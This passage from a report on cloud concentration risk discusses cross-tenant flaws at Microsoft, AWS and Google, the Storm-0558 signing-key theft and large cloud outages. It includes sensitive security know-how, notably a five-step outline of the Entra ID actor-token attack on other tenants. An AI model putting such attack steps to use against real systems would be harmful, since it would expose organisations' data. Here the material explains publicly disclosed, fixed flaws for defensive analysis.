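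Azurescape counts against the argument that one expert team keeps everything up to date. Azure Container Instances runs containers for customers who don't want to manage servers. In 2021, researchers at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Microsoft was running these containers with software from October 2016 that had publicly known flaws. According to Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape*, the software managing the clusters dated from 2017 and 2018.

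Breaking out of a container was therefore easy, but Microsoft had prepared for that by giving each customer a separate virtual machine. The researchers got further because a Microsoft program called the bridge attached its own token to each customer command it passed on. They read the token on the machine they had captured and used it to take control of the cluster, which held about 100 customers' containers. After Microsoft stopped sending the token, the researchers found a second way to take control of the cluster, which Microsoft also closed.

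The bridge already contained a fix for a different known flaw in the old software, so somebody at Microsoft had been checking it for flaws. But customers could not find out that their containers ran on five-year-old software.

### Flaws at AWS and Google

AWS Glue prepares data for analysis. In 2021 Orca Security used a Glue feature to obtain the service's own credentials, and an internal misconfiguration let its researchers gain full administrator rights over Glue in a whole region. Every Glue customer has at least one role that trusts the service, and the researchers could have taken on those roles. They tested this only on their own accounts.

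Customers who had used Glue once, years before, were also exposed unless they had deleted the role, according to The Stack's *AWS Glue vulnerability let security researchers take over the cloud service*. Qubole's former customers left themselves open in the same way, but Glue customers had trusted AWS. AWS had a partial fix by the next morning and a complete one in all regions within six days.

Google's Looker Studio turns data into charts that people can share. Tenable, another security company, reported nine cross-tenant flaws in it in June 2025. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability Through Stored Credentials* (2025) describes one that people with permission only to view a report could exploit. If they copied the report, the copy kept the owner's stored database credentials, which let them run their own commands on the owner's database.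 An attacker needed a report to start from, so this flaw exposed far fewer customers at once than a credential for the whole service would have.

CodeBreach, found in August 2025, involved CodeBuild, a build service that AWS uses to automatically test proposed changes to code it publishes on GitHub. A filter was meant to admit only proposals from trusted GitHub accounts, which it recognised by number. The filter lacked two characters that mark where a number begins and ends, so it also admitted any longer number that contained a trusted one. For example, a filter for a hypothetical account 12345 would also have admitted account 9123456.

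Wiz's *CodeBreach* says its researchers could take over the JavaScript library behind the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts. They told Cybersecurity Dive that this could have grown into a "platform-wide compromise". AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) replies that the mistake was in the settings of four of AWS's own projects, not in CodeBuild, and that AWS blocked the attack within 48 hours. Nobody inserted harmful code. Strictly speaking, this was not a cross-tenant flaw, because an attacker would have reached customers through altered software, as Russian spies did in the SolarWinds attack.

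### CosmosEscape

In November 2025 a Wiz team that included Ohfeld and Tzadik reported a flaw in Cosmos DB that was worse than the one from 2021. An early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI vulnerability researcher, helped find it. This flaw and CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in the identity service Entra ID, are among the most far-reaching cloud flaws made public.

Customers can query Cosmos DB in a language called Gremlin. The service turned each Gremlin query into program code and ran it under restrictions, which the researchers bypassed. They could then run commands on the database gateway, a server that carries out queries for many customers. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* reports that the gateway stored no customer databases but could fetch the primary key of any account it needed to reach. It fetched these with a single key that worked for every customer in every region, which the researchers called the Cosmos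 Master Key. The same key gave access to a directory of accounts where an attacker could look up a specific organisation.

Blocking connections from the internet had protected some customers in 2021, but it would not have helped this time, because the gateway itself enforced the block. Microsoft keeps data for Entra ID, Teams and Copilot in Cosmos DB, and Wiz concluded that these databases were exposed as well, though it did not report opening any of them.

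Microsoft blocked the Gremlin route within 48 hours, but removing the master key took until July 2026. During those eight months, any other way onto a gateway might have led to the key. Microsoft did extensive penetration testing to look for other ways in and found none.

The table compares the eight flaws. The fourth column gives the time from the researchers' report until the provider stopped the attack.

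| Flaw | Provider and service | Reach | Time to stop the attack | Evidence of use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Microsoft, Cosmos DB | Several thousand customers, in several regions | 2 days | Microsoft found none; Wiz doesn't know |
| Azurescape, 2021 | Microsoft, Container Instances | All containers in a cluster, about 100 | "Shortly after" the report | None known to Unit 42 |
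| Superglue, 2021 | AWS, Glue | Glue's customers in a region | 1 day in part, 6 days everywhere | AWS ruled it out from its logs |
| AutoWarp, 2021 | Microsoft, Automation | Customers whose scripts ran on the same machine | 4 days | Microsoft found none |
| SynLapse, 2022 | Microsoft, Synapse and Data Factory | Any workspace whose name the attacker knew | 101 days | Microsoft found none |
| LeakyLooker, 2025 | Google, Looker Studio | Databases connected to customers' reports | Reported June 2025, since fixed | None known |
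| CodeBreach, 2025 | AWS, its public code projects | Potentially all users of a common AWS library | 2 days | AWS found none |
| CosmosEscape, 2025 | Microsoft, Cosmos DB | Every database in the service | 2 days; 8 months to remove the key | Microsoft found none |

### Quick repairs and late news

Of the six flaws with a known repair time, the provider fixed five within a week, faster than many owners of Exchange servers patched theirs in 2021. SynLapse allows a comparison of repairs by the provider and by customers within one product, because some customers ran the faulty component on their own machines. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2022-033* (2022) told those who had turned off automatic updates to install the fix themselves. Other customers did not have to do anything.

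But a provider can start a central repair only when it learns of the flaw. The notebook flaw in Cosmos DB was open for at least six months before Wiz reported it. A company that suspects a flaw in its own database server can inspect the settings, hire someone to attack the server, or unplug it. Cosmos DB's customers could not see that Microsoft had put the firewall inside the container, and they had no way to cancel the master key.

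Customers also learn of these flaws late. The public heard of AutoWarp 91 days after Microsoft did, of SynLapse after 125 days and of CosmosEscape after 252. Providers have the same reason to keep quiet during a repair as OVHcloud had with Januscape. With CosmosEscape, companies spent eight months deciding what to store in Cosmos DB without knowing that one key gave access to all of it.

### What anyone can count

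In 2022 Amitai Cohen and Alon Schindel of Wiz and the AWS security expert Scott Piper started *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, a public catalogue of cloud flaws. It grew out of a list of providers' security mistakes that Piper had kept for years. The Stack reported that the founders created it because providers rarely gave such flaws public identification numbers. The catalogue contains only publicly known flaws, so its totals depend on what researchers looked for, found and chose to publish, and nobody outside the providers can say how many cross-tenant flaws there have been.

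The eight flaws in the table are well-documented cases, not a random sample. Seven were cross-tenant. Five were Microsoft's, two were AWS's and one (a group of nine) was Google's. Microsoft's higher count doesn't prove that Azure is weaker, because Wiz and Orca found six of the eight, and researchers tend to return to systems they already understand, as Wiz did with Cosmos DB.

Rewards also influence where researchers look. Microsoft paid $60,000 for SynLapse, and Google's cloud programme has paid out about $3.6 million in a year. How Microsoft handled particular flaws is better evidence against it, because that does not depend on how many people were searching. Two of its patches for SynLapse failed, and Azurescape involved software from 2016.

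No criminals or spies are known to have used any of the eight flaws, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if the eight were a random sample and every misuse came to light, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no misuse among them if attackers were using 31 per cent of such flaws (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The sample is also biased, because researchers found and reported all eight, while a flaw that an attacker finds first and uses quietly enters the record only when somebody notices.

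The quality of the logs therefore matters a great deal. AWS checked Glue's logs back to the service's launch, more than 50 months earlier, and declared that it had "conclusively determined" that only the researchers had used the flaw. Microsoft had similarly strong evidence when it repaired a second flaw in Cosmos DB's notebooks in October 2022. An attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit number within an hour, and the many wrong guesses would have shown up in the logs. The evidence that nobody misused AutoWarp is thinner. Microsoft's *Disclosure of Vulnerability in Azure Automation Managed Identity Tokens* (2022) states only that the company "has not detected evidence of misuse", and requests that stay inside one machine may leave few traces.

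The security firms that report cloud flaws and the providers whose services contain them both have an interest in how serious the flaws look. Wiz, Orca, Tenable and Palo Alto Networks all sell cloud security, and Wiz's buyer, Google, competes with Microsoft. The newsletter Last Week in AWS criticised Orca for overstating the severity of Superglue and a second AWS flaw, and criticised AWS for preferring not to discuss such flaws unless forced. A Tenable engineer quoted by TechTarget in 2022 accused Microsoft of routinely playing down flaws in its cloud.

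### Numbering and disclosure

Flaws in ordinary software receive a CVE identifier, a public number that lets security teams, scanning tools and governments refer to the same problem. Wiz gave ChaosDB a name and a website partly because cloud flaws didn't get CVE identifiers. SynLapse did receive one, CVE-2022-29972, for the faulty component that some customers had installed themselves.

*Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that providers still don't fully disclose flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves, although a US government review board had clearly recommended full disclosure after the 2023 theft of mail from Exchange Online. The government dissolved the board in early 2025. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to assign public tracking numbers (CVEs) to critical cloud flaws, but each company judges for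 itself what is critical, and the Atlantic Council argues that this distorts the public data.

Flaws in Cosmos DB have not received CVE identifiers consistently. Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk* reports that the CosmosEscape flaw exposed every database in the service, yet had no CVE identifier when Wiz published it. Two months later, Microsoft assigned an identifier to another Cosmos DB flaw, which it rated critical and marked as not exploited (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-69857*, 2026).

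Missing CVE identifiers also skew the comparison between clouds and self-run servers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list had 1,551 entries in March 2026, and a flaw without a CVE identifier can't go on it. Anyone who uses it to compare the two will find many flaws in products like Exchange Server and very few in the clouds' internal services, even if attackers exploit both equally often.

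Besides compulsory disclosure, the Atlantic Council's main concern is that providers don't pool what they learn. Each runs its own reward programme, decides what to pay and has no duty to publish the results. When a researcher finds a type of mistake in one cloud, nobody is responsible for checking whether the others have made it too. The others may often have made the same mistake, because separately developed services can share open-source components or follow similar designs. In July 2025 Wiz published a container escape in a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, and the flaw put customers at risk whichever cloud they used.

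## Stolen keys and forged tokens: Storm-0558 and shared identity systems

Most of the cross-tenant flaws described so far exposed a single service, such as a database or a script scheduler. An identity service controls access to nearly all of a provider's services. Anyone who can forge its tokens can read mail, files and databases, because each service will treat the intruder as a legitimate user.

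### What a signing key does

For each signing key, an identity service publishes a matching public key. Any program can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make a new one.

In a toy version of RSA, the method used to sign many of Microsoft's tokens, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the signing key 7. The identity service reduces the token's text to a short number, say 4. It then computes 4⁷, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16, to the token as a signature. A mail server that receives the token computes 16³, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the text. If someone has altered the text so that it reduces to 5, the check fails. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the secret 7. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and no one has publicly shown a practical way to work out the signing key from a number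 that large.

A correct signature proves only that somebody with the signing key wrote the token. The mail server also has to check that this key may sign for this kind of account, that the token is for this service and this tenant, and that it hasn't expired. In both cases in this section, a service left out one of these checks.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure or capture brings down or exposes everything that depends on it, and a signing key is a clear example. A thief who has one can forge tokens, and needs no password because a token is evidence that the login has already taken place. For the same reason, requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help, and neither does teaching employees to recognise fraudulent emails. The attack can work even if the victim's own systems have no flaws. The thief can forge the tokens on a private computer, so the provider sees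 no failed logins that might raise suspicion.

### How an old consumer key opened government mail

The main public account of the 2023 theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board, a panel of officials and security executives, to investigate major incidents. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group of spies, active since about 2000, with links to the Chinese government.

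Microsoft has two identity systems. One, designed more than 20 years ago, serves consumers, such as people with Hotmail addresses. The other, now called Entra ID, serves organisations. Each has its own signing keys.

Providers limit the damage from a lost key by replacing keys regularly, which they call rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation for organisations but still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 it stopped replacing them after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for ageing keys. Microsoft had planned to retire a 2016 consumer key in March 2021 but put this off, and the key still worked in 2023.

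That key should have given access only to consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up one address where their programs could look up the public keys of both identity systems. But it did not adequately update the code libraries that its own services and its partners used to check tokens, so the libraries did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, the mail service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

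Storm-0558 had somehow obtained the 2016 key. By 15 May 2023 at the latest, it was forging tokens and using them to read mail through the web version of Outlook. The start date is uncertain because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

Storm-0558 compromised 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. It also opened 503 personal accounts of people connected with these organisations. It read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which eventually found 13 compromised accounts, or about 4,600 emails per account.

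### Who noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that flagged programs that did not normally open the department's mailboxes. The alert used a log of each time somebody read a message, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the next day.

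Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected devices. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, especially Apple ones. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with its own key.

The Board criticised Microsoft for not noticing the theft on its own, but most customers had no better chance of noticing. The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence, so it couldn't see what had happened before Microsoft switched on the log for it. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had got in on 21 June, but logs later put the date at 6 June. The Board also heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, and that small ones would struggle to.

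One advantage of the shared service was that Microsoft could cancel the key for everybody once one unusually capable customer raised the alarm, so the other 21 organisations did not have to find the intruders themselves. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had no other working key. Because the key was no longer in legitimate use, Microsoft could also treat every token signed with it as a forgery and use those tokens to trace the victims.

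Notifying the victims was harder because some took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. This was sensible, but a new password doesn't stop an attacker who can forge tokens.

### The unexplained theft

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. When the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, Windows saved a copy of part of its memory, known as a crash dump. According to this explanation, the dump wrongly contained the key, and staff moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network to study the fault. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account that had access to the dump there.

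Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that the published account was inaccurate, but initially described the errors as "not material". It corrected the account on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Its leading hypothesis was still a version of the same theory.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. When the Board finished its review, the company still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had taken the key, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

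Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, and gave one of Affirmed's engineers a Microsoft login. Microsoft believes the spies had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021 they used this access to look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

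Without knowing how the thief got in, customers cannot ask whether Microsoft has closed that route, which makes the risk harder to judge. Microsoft did not know either, so it had to improve its defences against all 46 possibilities.

### What the key could have opened

According to the Board, the key and the faulty check allowed Storm-0558 to get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The group opened somewhat more than 500. The Board says Microsoft has more than one billion customers. If only one in ten of them had a mailbox the key could open, Storm-0558 opened about one mailbox in 200,000.

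The intruder in the Qubole thefts needed about a second for each role. At that speed, Storm-0558 could have opened about 3.6 million mailboxes in six weeks, far more than it did, though copying the messages would have taken longer and somebody would probably have noticed much sooner.

The Board found that the key could have given access to other Microsoft services besides mail, though Microsoft is confident that Storm-0558 used it only on mail. The key could also have given access to other companies' programs that accepted logins from Microsoft accounts, either by design or because they checked tokens badly.

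Microsoft believes that the spies limited the number of victims to avoid detection. The 2021 attacks on self-run Exchange servers reached many more organisations; ESET alone found intruders' web shells on more than 5,000 servers. The theft from the shared service reached fewer organisations, but it could have done much more damage.

In the example of 10,000 organisations, every capture of the provider counted as a breach at every customer. That is too pessimistic for espionage, because each additional victim makes discovery more likely and a discovered key is useless. Someone who wanted to destroy data or demand ransoms would have less reason to hold back, so it would be unwise to rely on attackers' restraint as a safeguard.

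### What other providers had in place

The Board also interviewed the other large American providers. Google, Amazon and Oracle had each designed their identity systems so that a single stolen key would give an attacker much less access.

Google was itself breached in 2009, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, and has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible. After the breach, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, even if its signature is valid. Google also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of tokens that it doesn't record.

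AWS gives each user or role separate secret credentials, from which it derives narrower signing keys, so no single key works for everyone. The customer's program signs each request, so somebody who intercepts one can only repeat the same action. At Oracle, each customer signs every request with its own pair of keys.

The Board listed eight safeguards, each used by at least one large provider, and judged that any of them would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. One is to hide proprietary data in genuine tokens, so that the provider can recognise forgeries that lack it. Another is to log information that lets customers trace all the tokens from one login.

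This is strong evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but weaker evidence that the others are safe, because the Board relied largely on what those companies told it about their own systems and had no break-in there to investigate. Stateful tokens also don't protect an outside program that accepts a provider's logins, because the program can't look tokens up in the provider's database.

### Administrator of almost any tenant

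In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way into other organisations' tenants that did not require a stolen key. He describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

Microsoft's programs often have to act for a user in another Microsoft program, for example when Exchange fetches something from SharePoint. To do this, Exchange requests an actor token from an old internal service. Microsoft signs this token, which lets Exchange act as any user in the tenant for 24 hours. Exchange wraps it in a second, unsigned token that names the user, and the receiving program accepts that name because the token inside is signed. Mollema found that he could obtain genuine actor tokens in his own tenant by using the credentials of its Exchange service.

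The flaw was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing an organisation's accounts and settings. It did not properly check that the actor token came from the tenant named in the wrapping. Microsoft's rule that a token carries no permissions in a tenant that hasn't authorised its holder was sound, but one old interface didn't enforce it. An attack would have gone like this:

1. Obtain an actor token in a tenant of one's own.
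2. Look up the target's tenant number, which is public.
3. Find the internal number of any user there. Microsoft assigned these in sequence, so an attacker could guess one within minutes or hours.
4. Write a wrapping that names this user, and use it to list the tenant's global administrators, who have full control.
5. Write another wrapping that names one of the administrators, then create new accounts or take over existing ones. These could open the organisation's mail, its files and everything it ran on Azure.

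Organisations can restrict logins through a feature called Conditional Access, for example by refusing unfamiliar devices. Actor tokens bypassed it, and no other setting would have helped, so even well-run tenants were exposed.

Reading a tenant's data through the old interface left no log for the customer. The data included staff details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops. Changes usually left a record, but under the name of a real administrator. The record also showed Exchange as the display name, and Mollema published a search for this combination.

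An attacker could have used guest accounts instead of guessing. When an employee of one company becomes a guest in another company's tenant, the guest entry contains the employee's internal number from the home tenant. Each captured tenant would therefore reveal users in others. If each revealed five tenants the attacker hadn't yet reached, the attacker could enter about two million more after nine rounds. The growth would slow as the lists began to overlap, but each tenant took only two requests, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first reached, because its consultants are often guests of customers.

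According to Mollema, the flaw probably did not let an attacker cross from the ordinary cloud into Microsoft's separate national clouds, which use their own signing keys. He couldn't test this because he had no access to a national cloud. If he is right, dividing an identity system into compartments can contain an attacker even when the code in each has the same flaw.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. On 6 August it also blocked customers from using his method to obtain actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

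Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw, and Mollema tested it only on tenants he had access to. Customers can search their own logs for suspicious changes, but a careful spy would have had good reason to read data without changing anything. Customers can't check for that themselves, so they depend on Microsoft's records, which outsiders haven't seen.

### The Entra ID bulletin of August 2026

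On 20 August 2026 Microsoft announced CVE-2026-69836, a flaw that allowed an outsider to run code in its identity service, Entra ID. Microsoft gave it the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026), the service turned untrusted data back into working program objects without proper checks. An intruder who can run code in an identity service might not need to steal a signing key, because the service could sign tokens for the intruder.

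Microsoft's bulletin at first marked the flaw as exploited. The next day, after The Hacker News asked about it, Microsoft changed the entry to "No" and said nobody had exploited the flaw. The company did not immediately explain the change (Jones, 2026, *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*).

The first entry may have been a clerical mistake. If so, the case reflects well on Microsoft, because one of its own engineers found the flaw, the company fixed it before the announcement, and customers did not have to do anything. But customers had no independent way to tell whether the entry was a clerical mistake or Microsoft had later revised its judgement.

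### Neglect or concentration?

The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave security too low a priority. If Microsoft had rotated its keys, or its mail service had rejected consumer keys, the spies could not have read the State Department's mail this way.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a later intrusion, in which Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into sensitive corporate email accounts. In March it added that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion, but took it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet corrected its weaknesses.

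Critics of concentration can accept all of this and still argue that one company's neglect shouldn't be able to expose so many others. The State Department had paid for the best logging, written its own alerts and watched them, and still lost 60,000 emails. The intruders who attacked SharePoint in 2025 also stole secret keys, but they took them from customers' own servers. Each set of keys let them back into only the server it came from, so they had to break into more than 400 systems one by one.

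Microsoft's size may also have contributed to the neglect. The company stopped rotating its consumer keys because the manual process had been linked to a large outage. When more customers depend on a key, a mistake in replacing it is more disruptive, so providers are more tempted to leave old keys in place. Automatic rotation, which staff can rehearse constantly, is therefore more valuable for large providers than for small ones.

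I think the evidence points to the very wide reach Microsoft had given one secret, the 2016 key, as the cause, rather than to market share. AWS is larger than Azure, yet by the Board's account it has no key that signs for all its customers. A much smaller company can make the same mistake as Microsoft. In October 2026 somebody used a single credential belonging to ConnectWise's cloud backup program to sign in to customers' Entra ID tenants. The security firm Huntress has confirmed sign-ins to 173 tenants, according to Fernando, in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*. Most software vendors reportedly also use one credential to connect to all their customers' tenants.

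Concentration does mean that a single mistake of this kind by one provider can reach further. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that the US standards institute NIST blamed recent token thefts and forgeries on a combination of weak key protection, overly broad trust and poor checking of tokens. NIST's draft advice on the matter is voluntary, as KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) points out.

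These cases give only a rough estimate of the number missing from the example of 10,000 organisations, the yearly chance that an intruder captures a provider's core systems. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have run public clouds for a combined total of roughly 50 years. If Storm-0558 counts as the one capture in that time, the rate is about 2 per cent per provider per year. With a single event, a standard 95 per cent interval is wide, running from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. In the example, the cloud was worse on average if the rate was above 3.1 per cent, and worse on the squared measure if it was above about 0.2 per cent. Both thresholds lie well inside the interval, so the record can't show whether the cloud is worse on either measure. It also can't include captures that nobody has noticed.

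### What Microsoft has changed, and who has checked

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* traces it to the Storm-0558 intrusion. The table compares five of the Board's safeguards with the progress Microsoft had reported by November 2025.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed in 2023 | What Microsoft reported |
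|---|---|---|
| Automatic rotation | The 2016 key would have stopped working years earlier | In place for consumer and Entra ID token-signing keys since 2024 |
| Isolated key storage | Stealing the key would have been harder | Keys moved to dedicated hardware; about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines moved to encrypted-memory servers |
| One standard library for checking tokens | Business mail would have refused the consumer key | Checks more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft |
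| Stateful tokens | Services would have refused tokens that Microsoft never issued | "High coverage for critical tokens" |
| Keys limited to fewer customers | The stolen key would have opened fewer mailboxes | In place for "many key types" |

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes the hardware change, and most of the other figures come from a Microsoft status page. The dedicated devices sign tokens on request but should never release the key itself. An intruder who took control of the signing service might still get it to sign forged tokens, but only until Microsoft regained control. Storm-0558, by contrast, could use its key for weeks without access to the signing service.

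Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, so if the list hasn't changed, ten are in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused programs and isolated 98.7 per cent of the credentials that could have let an intruder move between its environments. It has also built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings and network together to find weaknesses that appear only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the system's findings, which is a measure of false alarms and doesn't show how many weaknesses the system missed.

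Percentages like these can also mislead because attackers look for the exceptions. A figure of 94 per cent of tokens could hide an old interface that handles few tokens but gives access to every tenant. Mollema found such an interface 20 months after the initiative began. He also noted that Microsoft had said it was removing insecure old arrangements like actor tokens, but had not said how many of its services still used them.

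Microsoft has become more open about flaws it repairs itself. Between January 2025 and its November report, it published 53 CVE identifiers for cloud flaws that required no action from customers, and it cited transparency as its reason for announcing the Entra ID flaw of August 2026.

Microsoft describes a serious process for validating its progress figures before publication, but the process is internal. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board who was then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated systems. Joyce was well informed and had criticised the company, but he wrote this only five months after the initiative began.

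*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology site Thurrott, was more sceptical. It rejected Microsoft's claim that the initiative is the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had halted development of its main products during its 2002 security drive and did not do so this time. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

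The Board also recommended that every year CISA ask the major providers that serve the US government which of the safeguards they use, publish the answers, and name any company that refused to give them. The Board was later dissolved, so it could no longer press for this.

Outside researchers provide a different kind of check because they test Microsoft's systems rather than the company's own figures. In November 2025, the month of Microsoft's third progress report, Wiz reported the master key in Cosmos DB.

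## How far one failure spreads inside a cloud

Known break-ins at a provider's core are rare, but large outages happen every year, and providers usually publish how the fault spread. These accounts are the best public evidence about the internal barriers a cloud depends on. However, they describe accidents, and a barrier that fails to contain an overload may still stop an attacker.

### What the blast radius depends on

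How far a component's failure spreads depends on what goes wrong. If one of the Cosmos DB gateways that Wiz attacked had crashed, another would probably have taken over and few customers would have noticed. Wiz instead took control of one, which gave it a key to every database in the service. By contrast, when the gateway servers in front of Microsoft's mail stopped responding in November 2026, users in 74 countries and territories reported problems, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), but nobody gained access to their messages.

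Where a cloud failure starts is a poor guide to how far it spreads. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, reported that on 2 April 2026 a local fault in Microsoft's infrastructure cut off Microsoft 365 users in every major region for a little over an hour.

Suppose a provider divides its customers into *g* equal groups, each on its own servers, and a fault in one group escapes to all the others with probability *q*. On average, the fault reaches a share (1 − *q*)/*g* + *q* of customers. With 100 groups and a 1 per cent chance of escape, this is about 2 per cent, and half of it comes from the rare escapes. With 1,000 groups, the share falls only to 1.1 per cent. Once the groups are small, stronger barriers help more than extra groups. In the example of 10,000 organisations, the share of customers reached largely determined whether one cloud did better than separate servers.

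### How providers contain a fault

Providers have four main methods:

- Separate regions. Each region runs its own copy of most services, so a fault in Virginia should not affect Ireland.
- Independent groups of servers within a region, often called cells. Each cell handles part of the load.
- Staged roll-outs. The provider installs a change on a few servers, watches for errors, and then extends it in widening waves.
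- Running without the control plane. A virtual machine that has already started shouldn't need any further instructions to keep going.

Shuffle sharding limits the spread of a failure further by giving customers different but overlapping sets of cells. If a service has 100 cells and gives each customer two, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If one customer's traffic crashes both of its cells, only the one customer in 4,950 with the same pair is cut off completely. Another 4 per cent lose one of their two cells.

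A cell limits the damage from a failure only if not too much depends on it. On 30 July 2024, trouble in one cell that AWS used internally disrupted at least seven services in Northern Virginia for nearly seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*.

Some functions are hard to divide between regions. An employee's account has to work in every region, so the identity service needs a common record of it. The naming system has to give consistent answers wherever a query comes from. Traffic routing chooses between regions, so it has to operate above them. Providers also group such functions for convenience. AWS (2021) explained after an outage in Northern Virginia that one internal network carried monitoring, internal naming, authorisation and parts of the control plane for virtual machines.

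### AWS, 20 October 2025

This outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why DynamoDB's name in Northern Virginia no longer led to any address.

A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which servers DynamoDB's domain names should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. One Enactor was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but this was no longer true when it reached DynamoDB's main domain name, so it replaced a newer plan with an older one. Another Enactor, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted this one. The name lost all its addresses, and the automation couldn't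 restore them. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one, but the fault could occur only because more than one was running.

Engineers restored DynamoDB's DNS name after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The control plane for virtual machines needs DynamoDB to renew its lease on each physical server. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB returned. The control plane tried to renew them all, but the queue grew so long that leases timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted the machines that managed the leases. A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines, and automatic health checks took working machines out of service.

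Two of the four methods worked well. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work normally throughout, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them. The fault spread to other regions mainly through identity checks. A defect in Redshift, a data-analysis service, made it rely on an identity service in Northern Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used ordinary AWS user accounts with Redshift couldn't run queries. Some customers also had trouble logging in to the AWS Console in other regions.

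### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Internet traffic reaches many Azure customers and some of Microsoft's own services through Azure Front Door. It operates from more than 210 locations, and the same servers handle thousands of customers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that new versions of the software take two to three weeks to reach every location, but customers expect changes to their own settings to apply worldwide within five to ten minutes. That leaves much less time to notice a problem.

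Front Door failed twice that month, both times because of customers' settings. Before 9 October, a customer's change exposed a defect in the control plane, which then produced settings that some servers couldn't process. The protection system blocked those settings, but engineers bypassed it during a manual cleanup, and the resulting failure mainly affected Europe and Africa.

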